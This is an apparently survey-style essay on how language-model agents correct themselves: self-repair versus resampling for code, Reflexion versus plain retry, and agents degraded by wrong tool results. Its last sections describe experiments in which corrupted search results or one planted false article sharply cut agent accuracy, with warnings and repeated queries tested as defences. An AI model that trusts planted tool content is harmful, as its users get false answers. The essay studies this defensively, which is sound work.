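Guessing repeatedly also becomes risky when the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. GPT-4 accepted 18.6% of the invalid Blocksworld plans that Stechly and colleagues showed it. If each verdict is independent, GPT-4 has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of five invalid plans. In Valmeekam and colleagues' experiment, the self-critique loop ended with an invalid plan on 45 of the 100 puzzles, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of those plans. A search engine isn't a sound verifier either, so Gou and colleagues had to use the answer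 key to pick among their fresh samples.

Mathematical proofs written in the language Lean can be checked strictly and with little computation. *Par for the Proof* (2026) describes an agent that shortens existing Lean proofs by proposing rewrites and keeping each one that passes the checker and improves the score. Over 29 runs, its results depended on how many checked rewrites the budget allowed, not on how much information the agent had. The agent builds each attempt on its best version so far. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) reports that, when searching for proofs, repairing failed attempts using Lean's error messages proved 45 to 82 more of 1,990 theorems than sampling alone (2.3 to 4.1 percentage points). Each theorem had the same time limit in one of the comparisons, so the gain doesn't just reflect extra computation.

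### Repairing a program or writing a new one

Programming exercises usually come with tests that run the program on set inputs and check its outputs. If the same tests trigger repairs and decide the final score, they are always right about the score. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) used tests this way in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* and compared repair with writing the same total number of programs from scratch. For each repair, the model saw its failing program and the error message, explained the failure and wrote a new program.

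On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of coding challenges, GPT-4 did slightly better by repairing programs than by writing fresh ones, provided it started from varied drafts. Its success rate with ten drafts and one repair each was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs, but with two drafts and ten repairs each it was only 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Repair helped more on harder problems, where a fresh program is less likely to work. On competition problems, GPT-3.5's success rate rose by up to 34% relative to fresh programs. These figures don't count the tokens used for explanations, but Olausson and colleagues found the same general pattern when they counted them.

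Their repair condition combines the failed program, the test output and the explanation, none of which is used when writing a fresh program. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, added them one at a time. Three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder had up to eight retries on each of 378 programming tasks, and the retries stopped as soon as a program passed the tests.

| What the model saw when it retried | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
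|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Showing the failed program to the two smaller models made them do worse, and they tended to copy it. Across the three sizes, 33% to 68% of retries with the failed program in view were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. The test output gave no measurable improvement over the bare notice of failure. With the written diagnosis, the models solved zero, three and seven more tasks than with the test output alone, but chance could easily produce these differences, and the diagnosis used two to three times as many tokens.

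Verma also shows that the choice of comparison can make feedback appear helpful. The 1.5B model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt. Retries with test output raised that by 12.2 points, but retries without any feedback raised it by 18.3 points.

Stronger models lose less when they repair a failed program instead of writing a new one. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) allowed five attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, another programming benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B did better with new programs (79.9% against 76.8%), while Llama 3.3 70B did better with repairs (93.3% against 90.9%), as did Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%). Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% either way. The gaps are at most six problems, and the repairs used greedy decoding while the new programs used random sampling. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens.

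Among recent models, a model's strength doesn't determine whether step-by-step repair works better than repeated sampling. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark of debugging code for graphics processors, gave seven models five calls each. Repair worked better for four of them, by as much as 9.9 points for Qwen3.6-Plus, but GPT-5.4 did 5.6 points better with repeated sampling.

### What an explanation adds to the test output

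Self-Debug asks the model to start by describing what its program does, rather than what is wrong with it. In one example from *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the model must write a database query listing customers who have both an order "On Road" and an order "Shipped". Its query selects customers with either status. The mismatch becomes visible when the model explains the query in words and compares the explanation with the question.

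The model replaces "or" with "and", but now each order has to have both statuses at once, so the database returns an empty table. On the next turn the model explains why the table is empty and writes a query that finds the customers in each group and keeps those who appear in both. The empty table shows that something is wrong, and the explanation identifies the condition that caused it.

This example comes from Spider, a benchmark of database queries that has no tests. Self-Debug with explanations raised accuracy there by 2% to 3%, and by 9% on the hardest queries. On two programming benchmarks with tests, test results and explanations together raised accuracy by up to 12%. Explaining the original code before translating it into another programming language, without any debugging, also raised accuracy by 2% to 3%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from writing out the program's logic,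 as with chain of thought, rather than from finding a fault.

Self-Debug matched or beat baselines that sampled more than ten times as many programs. Without tests, a system can't check which of its samples is right and has to select one by other means, such as a vote, so this result conflicts less than it appears to with the good results for fresh programs.

Arimbur kept the error message in the repair prompt and varied how much the model explained the bug before writing new code. The results, converted into numbers of problems, show that Llama 3.3 70B repaired 11 of 31 failing programs within two rounds when it went straight to the new code, 18 of 28 when it first explained the bug in a sentence or two, and 20 of 26 when it reasoned through the error, its cause and the fix. Qwen3 32B also improved, from 6 of 20 to 10 of 19 and then 12 of 17. Llama 3.1 8B hardly improved, with 16, 17 and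 19 repairs out of 56.

These are separate runs with different failing programs, and in another run Llama 3.3 70B repaired 13 of 28 without explaining anything. The standard instructions also told the models to return only code, so an explanation may have helped simply because it gave them their only chance to reason before writing the program. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that a capable model uses an error message better if it writes about it first.

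The quality of the explanation also matters. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 people to explain why 40 of GPT-4's programs had failed, and had GPT-4 attempt 25 repairs for each explanation. With the human explanations, 52.6% of the repairs passed, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 used its own. For competition problems, the rates were 14.7% and 3.7%. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. The program, the tests and the repair model were the same, so the better explanations were responsible for the difference. The study did not test repairs without an explanation, so GPT-4's own explanations may have been no better than none.

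### Exact reports and inexact edits

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses writing tasks for which a checker can report every remaining fault, whereas a failed test doesn't always reveal everything wrong with a program. One group of tasks requires an exact number of words and certain phrases. Another requires particular words, sometimes in particular positions. A third sets the number of sentences and either bans words or limits each sentence's length. After each draft, the checker reports, for example, how many words to add and which phrases are missing.

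The experiment covered 19 models and 480 cases of each kind, with up to eight revisions. A run succeeded if a draft met all the requirements at once. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
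| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The strongest models now act on exact feedback almost every time, at least on tasks like these. Weaker models often don't, and size doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do, since Llama 3.1 8B had a higher mean score than both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. The scores include drafts that were right from the start, so they partly measure how well a model writes before it gets any feedback.

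To test revising separately from drafting, Jiang, Liu and colleagues had four small models revise the same drafts for 240 of the exact-length cases. Starting from drafts by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%. Llama did better with the other models' drafts, succeeding in 81.2% to 85.4% of cases. Those models succeeded in only 8.3% to 25.4% of cases when revising their own drafts. Llama's advantage therefore came from how it revised. The test didn't include the larger models.

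When the researchers varied the requested length of a fixed text, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for requests between ten words fewer and twenty words more. A critique couldn't have added any information about the error in length, because the report already gave the exact number of words to add or remove. At most, the critique could have given the model room to plan the edit.

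Failing runs also tended to repeat drafts exactly, with 79% to 90% of them doing so at least once, depending on the kind of task. About half of the failures on required words and 71% of those on sentence rules ended with the same draft three times in a row. Among runs on the exact-length task that were still failing after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to recover, even after adjustment for how far the current draft was from the target length.

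In one test, once Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B had begun to repeat themselves, everything in the conversation before the current draft and its fault report was removed. The models then produced a new draft on the next step 42 and 49 percentage points more often, respectively, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 21.7% and 8.3%.

A model could also abandon the draft. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) presents a method that starts a new solution as soon as revision stops changing the old one. The method matched a majority vote on three of five mathematics benchmarks with equal computation, and finished sooner. It is a sensible way to avoid wasted revisions, but this result isn't evidence that revising beats sampling.

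### Critiques written with the answer in hand

Reasoning questions leave more room for a critique to help, because knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't show where the reasoning failed. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave a model up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini was given the right answer and, where one existed, the full solution, and wrote a critique. Software masked the final answer if the critique contained it.

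These critiques helped far more than just telling the model that its answer was wrong. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 (73.3%) with critiques and 14 (46.7%) without them. This gain is much larger than most of the gains from detailed feedback in Stechly and colleagues' puzzles, probably because this critic had access to the solution and could explain how to continue.

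Even with such help, every model levelled off below the score it would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. On AIME, the best models fell 15 to 25 points short. The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the failures left after ten attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Depending on the dataset, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not incorporating clear and accurate feedback. People who checked a sample agreed with o4-mini's labels 96% of the time.

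GPQA is a set of science questions with four options each, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would score 100% by its fourth attempt. Maverick, told only that its answers were wrong, reached about 86% after ten attempts. The same tendency to repeat appears in the writing tasks. Making models avoid answers that had already failed raised their scores, but not to the level that full use of the critiques would have allowed. The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect results suggest that the problem may have shrunk since then.

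### A separate reader for the tool's output

A tool can be accurate without being able to judge the answer. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes an AI business analyst built by Dastidar's company, Leni. Claude Opus 4.6 edits a spreadsheet, and LibreOffice recalculates every formula. A small model trained for the purpose then compares the recalculated values with the instructions and flags errors for Claude to fix.

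On 397 spreadsheet tasks, this checker flagged eight results, all of them wrong, and Claude repaired six. The checker missed another 32 wrong results even though it was given the recalculated values. It therefore caught only a fifth of the errors, and the checking step raised the system's score by 1.5 points.

When Claude checked its own spreadsheets instead, with the same recalculated values, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar thinks this suggests that a separate observer judges an output better than the model that wrote it, because the writer tends to explain away its errors. On a second benchmark, where the task is to reject questions with invented premises, moving the judgment back to the main model lowered the score by 4 to 5 points. Each result comes from a single run, and a difference of four spreadsheets could be due to chance. The small checker also had special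 training that Claude lacked, so its advantage may have nothing to do with being separate. Using another company's general-purpose model as the checker would help distinguish the two explanations, but Leni hasn't run that test.

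## Written reflection compared with plain retry

In CRITIC, the model uses its critique to revise its current answer and doesn't see the critique again after the task ends. In Reflexion, the model keeps its written reflections for its next attempt at the same task. The simplest alternative is plain retry, in which the model attempts the task again without any reflections.

### Reflexion and its first tests

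*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three roles. An actor, often a ReAct agent, attempts the task. An evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a success or a failure. After a failure, a language model uses the attempt and its score to write a reflection, which the actor is given for the next attempt. Usually only the last one to three reflections are kept in memory, and the model's weights never change.

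In the HotpotQA test, agents answered 100 questions by searching Wikipedia. Software compared each answer with the dataset's answer. When the two differed, the agent wrote a reflection and tried again, until it had failed three times in a row. The score rose from 26% to 38% for gpt-3.5-turbo, from 39% to 51% for GPT-4 and from 30% to 55% for text-davinci-003.

The experiment used the right answer to decide when the agent should retry, a feature that Huang and colleagues criticised. When a question has only two candidates, telling the agent that its first answer is wrong also reveals the right one. One of the printed questions was whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been in more bands. After learning that "Pete Doherty" was wrong, the agent counted seven bands for each musician and answered "Jonny Craig", which was marked correct.

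A comparison with plain retry would remove this advantage, because both methods would receive the same signal. Shinn and colleagues report such a comparison in a single sentence. They let agents without reflections retry their failed questions at temperature 0.7, and the agents solved none of them.

Their more detailed test used chain of thought with the relevant Wikipedia text already in the prompt, so the model did no searching. Adding a reflection raised accuracy by 8 points, or eight questions, over showing the model only its previous attempt. That comparison condition may have been weak. Verma later found that small code models did worse when shown a failed attempt than when shown none, so the 8-point gain doesn't necessarily mean that reflection is better than a plain retry.

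One experiment tested the effects of reflection and tool feedback separately and together. GPT-4 solved 60% of 50 hard Rust programming problems at its first attempt. It still solved 60% when it revised using the results of tests it had written itself, 68% when it also used reflections, and 52% when it used reflections without tests. These results suggest that test results and reflections work better together, but the differences from 60% are only four problems each.

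One of the examples printed by Shinn and colleagues shows how hard it is to credit the reflection for a later success. The question asks which role on the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* made an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* famous. The agent found the film's cast, which included Sam Kelly, but then looked up the sitcom's star, Gorden Kaye, who wasn't in the film, and answered with Kaye's role. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have searched for Gorden Kaye, which was the search that had produced the wrong answer. On the next attempt it searched for Sam Kelly and got the question right. Shinn and colleagues present this as reflection finding a better search, but the successful search was not the one the agent had recommended in its reflection.

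Reflexion's best result came from AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulator, such as finding a mug and examining it under a lamp. With reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of learning, a success rate about 22 percentage points higher than with retries alone. On WebShop, where the agent must buy a product that matches a customer's request, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the reflections weren't helping.

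Plain retry first became competitive with written reflection on programming benchmarks. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 up to five attempts at each HumanEval problem, raising the temperature slightly each time and stopping when a program passed the example tests. Retrying was about as accurate as the best published agent they tested, and Reflexion cost over 50% more than retrying. In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) found that repeated chain-of-thought attempts beat Reflexion at the same cost on HotpotQA, HumanEval and the Game of 24, though they expect Reflexion to overtake retry on HumanEval with a larger budget.

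### The same first attempt and the same number of trials

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison. Each method starts from the same recorded first attempt. If that attempt fails, each method gets five more trials, and the methods differ only in the text they carry into the next trial.

On WebShop, three inexpensive models each tried to fill the same 100 shopping requests, with up to 15 actions per trial. These are the percentages solved within six trials:

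| Model | First attempt | Plain retry | Reflexion | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 28 | 39 | 55 | +16 (+8 to +25) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 45 | 51 | +6 (0 to +12) |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 33 | 50 | 46 | −4 (−12 to +4) |

With GPT-5.4 nano, reflection solved 19 requests that retry missed, and retry solved three that reflection missed. This difference would remain statistically significant after correction for all 18 comparisons in the experiment. Reflection did worse than retry with GLM, but that difference could easily be chance, since reflection alone solved six requests and retry alone solved ten. The intervals treat each recorded run as fixed, so they leave out variation between runs.

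Bai and colleagues ran the same comparison on MiniWoB, a collection of small browser tasks such as filling in a login form. Reflexion scored 3.4 points higher than plain retry with GPT-5.4 nano, 1.6 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1.3 points lower with GLM. The intervals for all three differences include zero.

The clearest harm came from another kind of written memory, in which the model keeps a sheet of notes and replaces it after every failure. With GLM on WebShop, this method scored 11 points below plain retry (95% interval −19 to −3).

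Reflexion and plain retry can do different amounts of work even with the same number of trials. On WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano used about 78,500 tokens per request with Reflexion and 21,700 with plain retry. The published averages also imply that it took about 6.2 actions per trial with reflections and 3.6 with retry, which is barely more than searching, opening a product and buying it.

The reflections may have helped GPT-5.4 nano mainly by making it less hasty. GLM already took 5.5 actions per trial with plain retry, and 7.6 with reflections, so it had less to gain from slowing down. A fixed instruction to compare several products before buying might have produced much of the same improvement without a diagnosis of the failure, but the experiment doesn't include this useful control.

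### Withholding the reflection

Bai and colleagues also ran tests on HotpotQA and AlfWorld, the two settings where Reflexion had done well in 2023. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, with five trials per question on HotpotQA and six per task on AlfWorld. After a failure, the agent always received its reflections in some runs and never received them in others. In the rest, the software hid them at random before some trials, while the model kept writing new ones.

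| Chance of hiding the reflections | AlfWorld, % solved | HotpotQA, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (always shown) | 76.1 | 49 |
| 25% | 81.3 | 45 |
| 50% | 77.6 | 49 |
| 75% | 76.1 | 46 |
| 100% (plain retry) | 74.6 | 50 |

On HotpotQA, every method started at 36%. Reflection was one or two questions ahead after the second, third and fourth trials, and one question behind at the end. The final difference of −1 point has a 95% interval from −5 to +3. This rules out an advantage of 12 points or more, like the one in the original test, but doesn't show that reflection is harmful.

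Reflection had a larger early lead on AlfWorld, solving 102 of the 134 tasks in the first three trials while plain retry solved 90. In the next three trials, the agent that always saw its reflections solved no additional tasks, while plain retry solved another ten. By the end, 15 tasks had been solved only with reflection and 13 only with plain retry.

Hiding the reflections a quarter of the time gave the best final score on AlfWorld, but its leads over always showing them (5.2 points, 95% interval −3.7 to +14.2) and over plain retry (6.7 points, −2.2 to +15.7) are uncertain. Only its average success over all six trials was clearly better than retry's, by 7.1 points (+0.9 to +13.3). On HotpotQA the same schedule had the lowest score of the five, so these results don't support 25% as a general setting.

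Bai and colleagues also report that the five schedules together solved 49 of the 58 AlfWorld tasks that failed at first, while the best single schedule solved 33. They take this as a sign that different schedules solve different tasks. But part of the difference must come from having five runs instead of one, so five runs of plain retry would have been a fairer comparison.

### Following a diagnosis or trying afresh

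A failed attempt usually has more than one possible explanation. Bai and colleagues propose that a reflection saves attempts when the agent has identified the right cause, but wastes them when it has settled on a wrong one, because the agent then stops trying alternatives. They describe this as a trade-off between exploiting what the agent believes it has learned and exploring alternatives.

A simple calculation shows how this could produce an early lead that later disappears. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds with probability $p$. Suppose also that a share $s$ of reflections are right and raise the chance of success to $q$, while the others rule out success for as long as the agent follows them. After $k$ retries, the shares of tasks solved are

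$$\text{retry: } 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{reflection: } s\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^k\bigr].$$

With $p = 0.15$, $q = 0.6$ and $s = 0.5$, reflection solves 30% of tasks after one retry, while plain retry solves 15%. After five retries, plain retry solves 56% and reflection 49%, because reflection can never solve more than half the tasks. Occasionally retrying without the reflection would give the wrongly diagnosed tasks another chance. Real agents write a new reflection after each failure, so the comparison also depends on how often they drop a bad diagnosis.

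In the paper's opening WebShop example, the agent buys an unsuitable product on its first attempt. When it simply retries, it picks a different product and succeeds on the second attempt. When it keeps its account of the failure for later attempts, it fails all five remaining attempts.

In another WebShop case, the agent bought a kosher sea salt that earned half of the possible score. With Reflexion, it reopened and bought the same salt five more times. In a separate case, the customer wanted make-up foundation in the shade MN4, and the agent selected the right shade on an unsuitable product. At its second attempt with Reflexion, it tried another product but forgot the shade. For the last four attempts, it returned to the original product with the right shade.

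Bai and colleagues selected these two cases using rules that required Reflexion to fail, so the cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. In another case, which they chose without regard to the outcome, Reflexion succeeded on the third attempt and plain retry failed all six times.

Reflection made the agent vary its actions, though often within the same mistaken plan. In the runs that sometimes hid the reflections, the agent exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in 10.9% of AlfWorld trials when it could see its reflections and 37.6% when it could not. On HotpotQA, the figures were 4.9% and 20.0%. None of the exact repeats succeeded, as one would expect from taking the same actions in the same environment.

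The code models that Verma tested copied their failed programs far more often, though a written diagnosis reduced near-identical copies by about a third. A Reflexion agent usually carries forward only its notes, which may be why it copies less. Verma also found that showing the failed program did less harm when first attempts were better. The loss was 13.8 points for a model that initially solved 20% of the tasks and 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. This pattern did not hold on WebShop, where GPT-5.4 nano had the worst first attempts and gained the most.

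Other work also suggests that bad diagnoses persist. *MAR* (2025) reports that in a replication of Reflexion on HotpotQA and HumanEval, reflections tended to repeat earlier mistakes. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of Reflexion runs on AlfWorld with gpt-3.5-turbo. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed a reflection, at least half of the later reflections were near copies of earlier ones. By their count, none of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks mentioned the right object. When the task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

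That count is hard to reconcile with the rest of their data. The same paper reports that the agent solved all 16 tasks in the original runs, taking from 2 to 14 trials, but an agent looking for a tomato shouldn't be able to solve a task that requires delivering a mug. The analysis may have matched some logs to the wrong tasks. When Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and wiped the memory before every trial, the agent solved two of them on the first trial, compared with seven and eight trials in the original runs. It didn't solve any of the other 14 within ten trials. The two early successes could be luck, so they are weak evidence that the memory had been hindering the agent.

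### Why plain retry did better in 2026

On HotpotQA, reflection worked about as well in the 2026 rerun as it had in 2023. It added 13 points to GPT-4o mini's first-attempt score in the rerun, compared with 12 points for both gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in the original test. But plain retry did better in the rerun, where it solved 14 of 64 failed questions, than in the original test, where it solved none.

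A result of zero is plausible for the older models. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, let a ReAct agent using GPT-3.5 retry 100 HotpotQA questions. Its score rose from 32% to 38% with 50 attempts and to 42% with 250, while Reflexion reached 51%. If 50 attempts added only six correct answers, a handful could well add none. GPT-3.5 seems to have kept making the same mistakes, and a reflection led it to try something else. GPT-4o mini produced different answers without reflections.

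The change of model is the most likely explanation, but the experiments also differed in their prompts and stopping rules, and possibly in how randomly the models chose their words. Retry depends heavily on this randomness. In Potamitis and Arora's tests on the Game of 24, GPT-4o mini's success with repeated chains of thought rose with every increase in temperature, and at temperature 1 it solved all the puzzles with half the budget. The many exact repeats in the AlfWorld rerun suggest that more variety could have improved retry there.

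AlfWorld doesn't follow the same pattern. Plain retry reached about 75% in both years, but reflection fell from 97% to 76%. The original agent had 12 rounds of learning, and the later one had only six trials. More trials probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since the later agent had stopped improving after its third trial.

On WebShop, later results favoured reflection more than earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues found Reflexion only slightly ahead of repeated ReAct, at 35% against 32%, and described many of its reflections as generic. *Retroformer* (2023), which trains a model to write better reflections, also improved WebShop success by only 4% and suggests that verbal feedback may not suit that environment. In Bai and colleagues' tests three years later, reflection had its largest advantage over retry on WebShop, with GPT-5.4 nano. The three datasets don't support a general claim that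 reflection has lost its value as models improved. The result depends on what a model does when it simply tries again, which has to be measured for each model and task.

### Dividing the remaining trials

Bai and colleagues' own method, VEX², prompts the model to keep several explanations open. After each failure, a scheduler (another call to the same language model) receives the task, the record of failed attempts and the number of trials left. It writes a tree of possible plans and divides the remaining trials among them. It marks one plan for the next attempt, holds some in reserve and gives others no trials. The agent reads the whole response before it starts again.

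In the foundation case, the agent had successfully selected the shade, MN4, so the scheduler treated that as unlikely to be the problem. It assigned three of the five remaining trials to a different product for sensitive skin, two to rechecking the first product's options, and none to repeating the purchase. The agent then chose MN4 on another product and succeeded on its second attempt.

VEX² scored higher than plain retry with all three models on both benchmarks. On WebShop the gains were 17 points with GPT-5.4 nano (95% interval +10 to +25), 16 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (+9 to +23) and 8 with GLM (−1 to +17). With GPT-5.4 nano it scored 1 point higher than Reflexion (−8 to +10), so it helped most where ordinary reflection had done worse.

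The scheduler's response is still a written reflection, but its prompt requires the model to consider more than one cause and to separate what the agent observed from what it only suspects. The agent can ignore the division of trials, and Bai and colleagues tested the method only as a whole, so the benefit may come from the list of alternatives alone. VEX² also used 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens as plain retry on WebShop, and 2.6 to 4.1 times as many on MiniWoB, where it gained 1.6 to 6.6 points.

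## Misleading tool results, warnings and repeated queries

On HotpotQA, CRITIC sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one after reading accurate search results. When the results themselves are wrong, an agent that relies on them may do worse than one with no information. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, measured this by changing only what the tool returned. They also tested two simple fixes: a written warning that tools may be wrong, and a check that runs each query twice. Few other studies directly compare written warnings with repeated tool use.

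### One agent and three kinds of reply

The test uses a ReAct agent, which has up to eight steps to search a small Wikipedia-like collection and answer. The prompt, the available actions and the decoding are the same in all three conditions. In the first, the tool returns the page that best fits the query. In the second, it returns a paragraph from one of the other articles that come with the HotpotQA question. In the third, it returns no evidence, so the agent has to rely on its memory.

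| Test and model | True replies | Wrong replies | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1), Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 4.7 | 22.3 |
| HotpotQA (F1), Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| HotpotQA (F1), GPT-4o | 65.8 | 2.8 | 52.7 |
| Fever (accuracy), Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 11.0 | 67.1 |
| GSM8K with a calculator (accuracy), Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 14 | 52 |

Every model did worse with wrong replies than with no evidence. The GPT-4o and calculator tests used only 100 questions each and the other HotpotQA tests 300, but most of the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. A better search engine didn't remove the problem. Qwen's F1 rose to 54.9 when true replies came only from the articles containing the supporting facts, but it was still 4.8 with wrong replies. Writing a short plan before the first search didn't solve the problem either. Qwen scored 0.2 with a plan and wrong replies.

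The wrong replies on HotpotQA were ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs that mostly failed to answer the query but weren't necessarily false. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps in this condition, so many runs probably ended without a proper answer. Its score of 2.8 may therefore be due more to searching when it should have given up on the tool than to believing false evidence.

The scores without evidence also understate how well the models can answer from memory. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9 F1, while the older LLaMA-2-7B had reached 24.0 EM from memory in Gou and colleagues' tests. The samples and prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests that Llama-3.1 kept putting off its answer while the tool returned nothing useful.

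The calculator test supports the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of the problems with a working calculator and 52% when the calculator returned nothing. Liu and colleagues had measured 83.6% on GSM8K for a Qwen2.5 model of this size without a calculator, so even the working calculator may not have helped. The agent apparently stopped doing sums it could have done itself.

*Tools Fail* (2024) had already used a broken calculator to test whether models notice wrong outputs when there is no error message. In Zhang and colleagues' version, whole-number results were off by about 10%, an error that is easy to overlook in the middle of a word problem.

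### Plausible pages and a single false article

Two further conditions used subtler errors. In one, the agent could search only HotpotQA's distractor articles, which cover related topics but lack the supporting facts. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 F1, still well below its 22.3 without evidence. In the other, the first search returned a distractor and later searches worked normally. Qwen then scored 39.1, only 5.7 points below its score when all replies were true.

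Zhang and colleagues also report that corrupting only the first search result accounts for a large share of Qwen's losses, whereas GPT-4o could tolerate one bad result. This is hard to reconcile with the 5.7-point loss, unless an irrelevant paragraph at the start is much more harmful than a related article.

A single false article can do far more damage. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated thousands of articles about invented organisations and events so that models couldn't answer from memory. When they placed one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the true articles remained available and the agent had up to 100 rounds of tool use. It averaged 6.61 tool calls per question, compared with 6.45 without the false article.

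Qwen probably recovered because a distractor article doesn't answer the question, which gives the agent a reason to keep searching. Shah and Ozgur's false articles, by contrast, supplied specific claims, invented studies and statistics on the topic of the question, so the agent could stop there. Another search would often have exposed the error, because several independent articles supported the true answer and usually only one supported the false one. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though the sample was small and came from one of the four invented worlds.

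### A warning compared with a second query

To compare two repairs, Zhang and colleagues corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the search results on HotpotQA. The first repair added a sentence or so to the prompt, warning the agent that tool feedback may be unreliable. In the second, software outside the model drew two results independently for each query and divided the number of words they shared by the number of distinct words across both. If the fraction was at least one half, the agent received the result. Otherwise, the software told the agent that the search had found nothing.

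These are the changes in F1 compared with no repair:

| Repair and model | 30% corrupted | 50% corrupted | 70% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, Qwen2.5-7B | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Warning, Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Repeated query, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Repeated query, Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

The warning helped a little in every case. Repeating the query helped Qwen about as much at the two higher rates of corruption, but it made Llama worse at all three. This difference between the models is more informative than any single figure, because Zhang and colleagues give no error margins for these changes, and with about 300 questions a difference of three or four points could be chance.

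The check never passed a corrupted result, so missed errors can't explain why it harmed Llama. But it also rejected true results. If a share $\rho$ of results is corrupted, two independent draws are both true with probability $(1-\rho)^2$, which is 49%, 25% and 9% at the three corruption rates. The software accepted 51%, 23% and 8% of Qwen's results, close to these probabilities. Without the check, the agent would have received true results 70%, 50% and 30% of the time.

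Whether this trade pays depends on how well the agent does with no result. Let $g$ be its score with true results, $w$ its score with wrong ones and $m$ its score with none. The check turns a share $\rho$ of wrong results into empty ones, which gains $m-w$ each time. It also discards a share $\rho(1-\rho)$ of true results because the second draw was corrupted, which loses $g-m$ each time. Treating each run as if it depended on a single result, the change is roughly

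$$\Delta \approx \rho\,(m-w) - \rho(1-\rho)\,(g-m).$$

For Qwen, the scores in the first table predict changes of +0.6, +3.2 and +7.6 points, close to the measured +0.5, +3.6 and +5.9. Llama scored only 2.9 without evidence, so removing a wrong result gains almost nothing, while removing a true one loses 36 points. The formula therefore predicts losses of 6.8, 7.7 and 5.6 points for Llama. The measured losses were smaller, perhaps because the agent could search again after an empty reply.

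The same effect appears within Qwen's results when Zhang and colleagues divide the questions by whether the model could answer them without tools. With 70% of tool results corrupted, the check increased Qwen's correct answers by 20 on the 73 questions it could answer from memory and reduced them by 3 on the other 227. With 50% corrupted, the changes were a gain of 15 and a loss of 6. The losses could easily be due to chance, so for Qwen the evidence that the check does harm is much weaker than the evidence that it helps when the model already knows the answer.

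A more useful repair might show the agent both results. With 70% corruption, at least one of two results is true 51% of the time, while the check passes a true result only 9% of the time. The agent would have to decide which result answers the question, and a written critique might help. Neither repair included a request for one. The warning did not refer to any particular result, and the repeated query used a word count to compare the two results.

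### Errors that repeat

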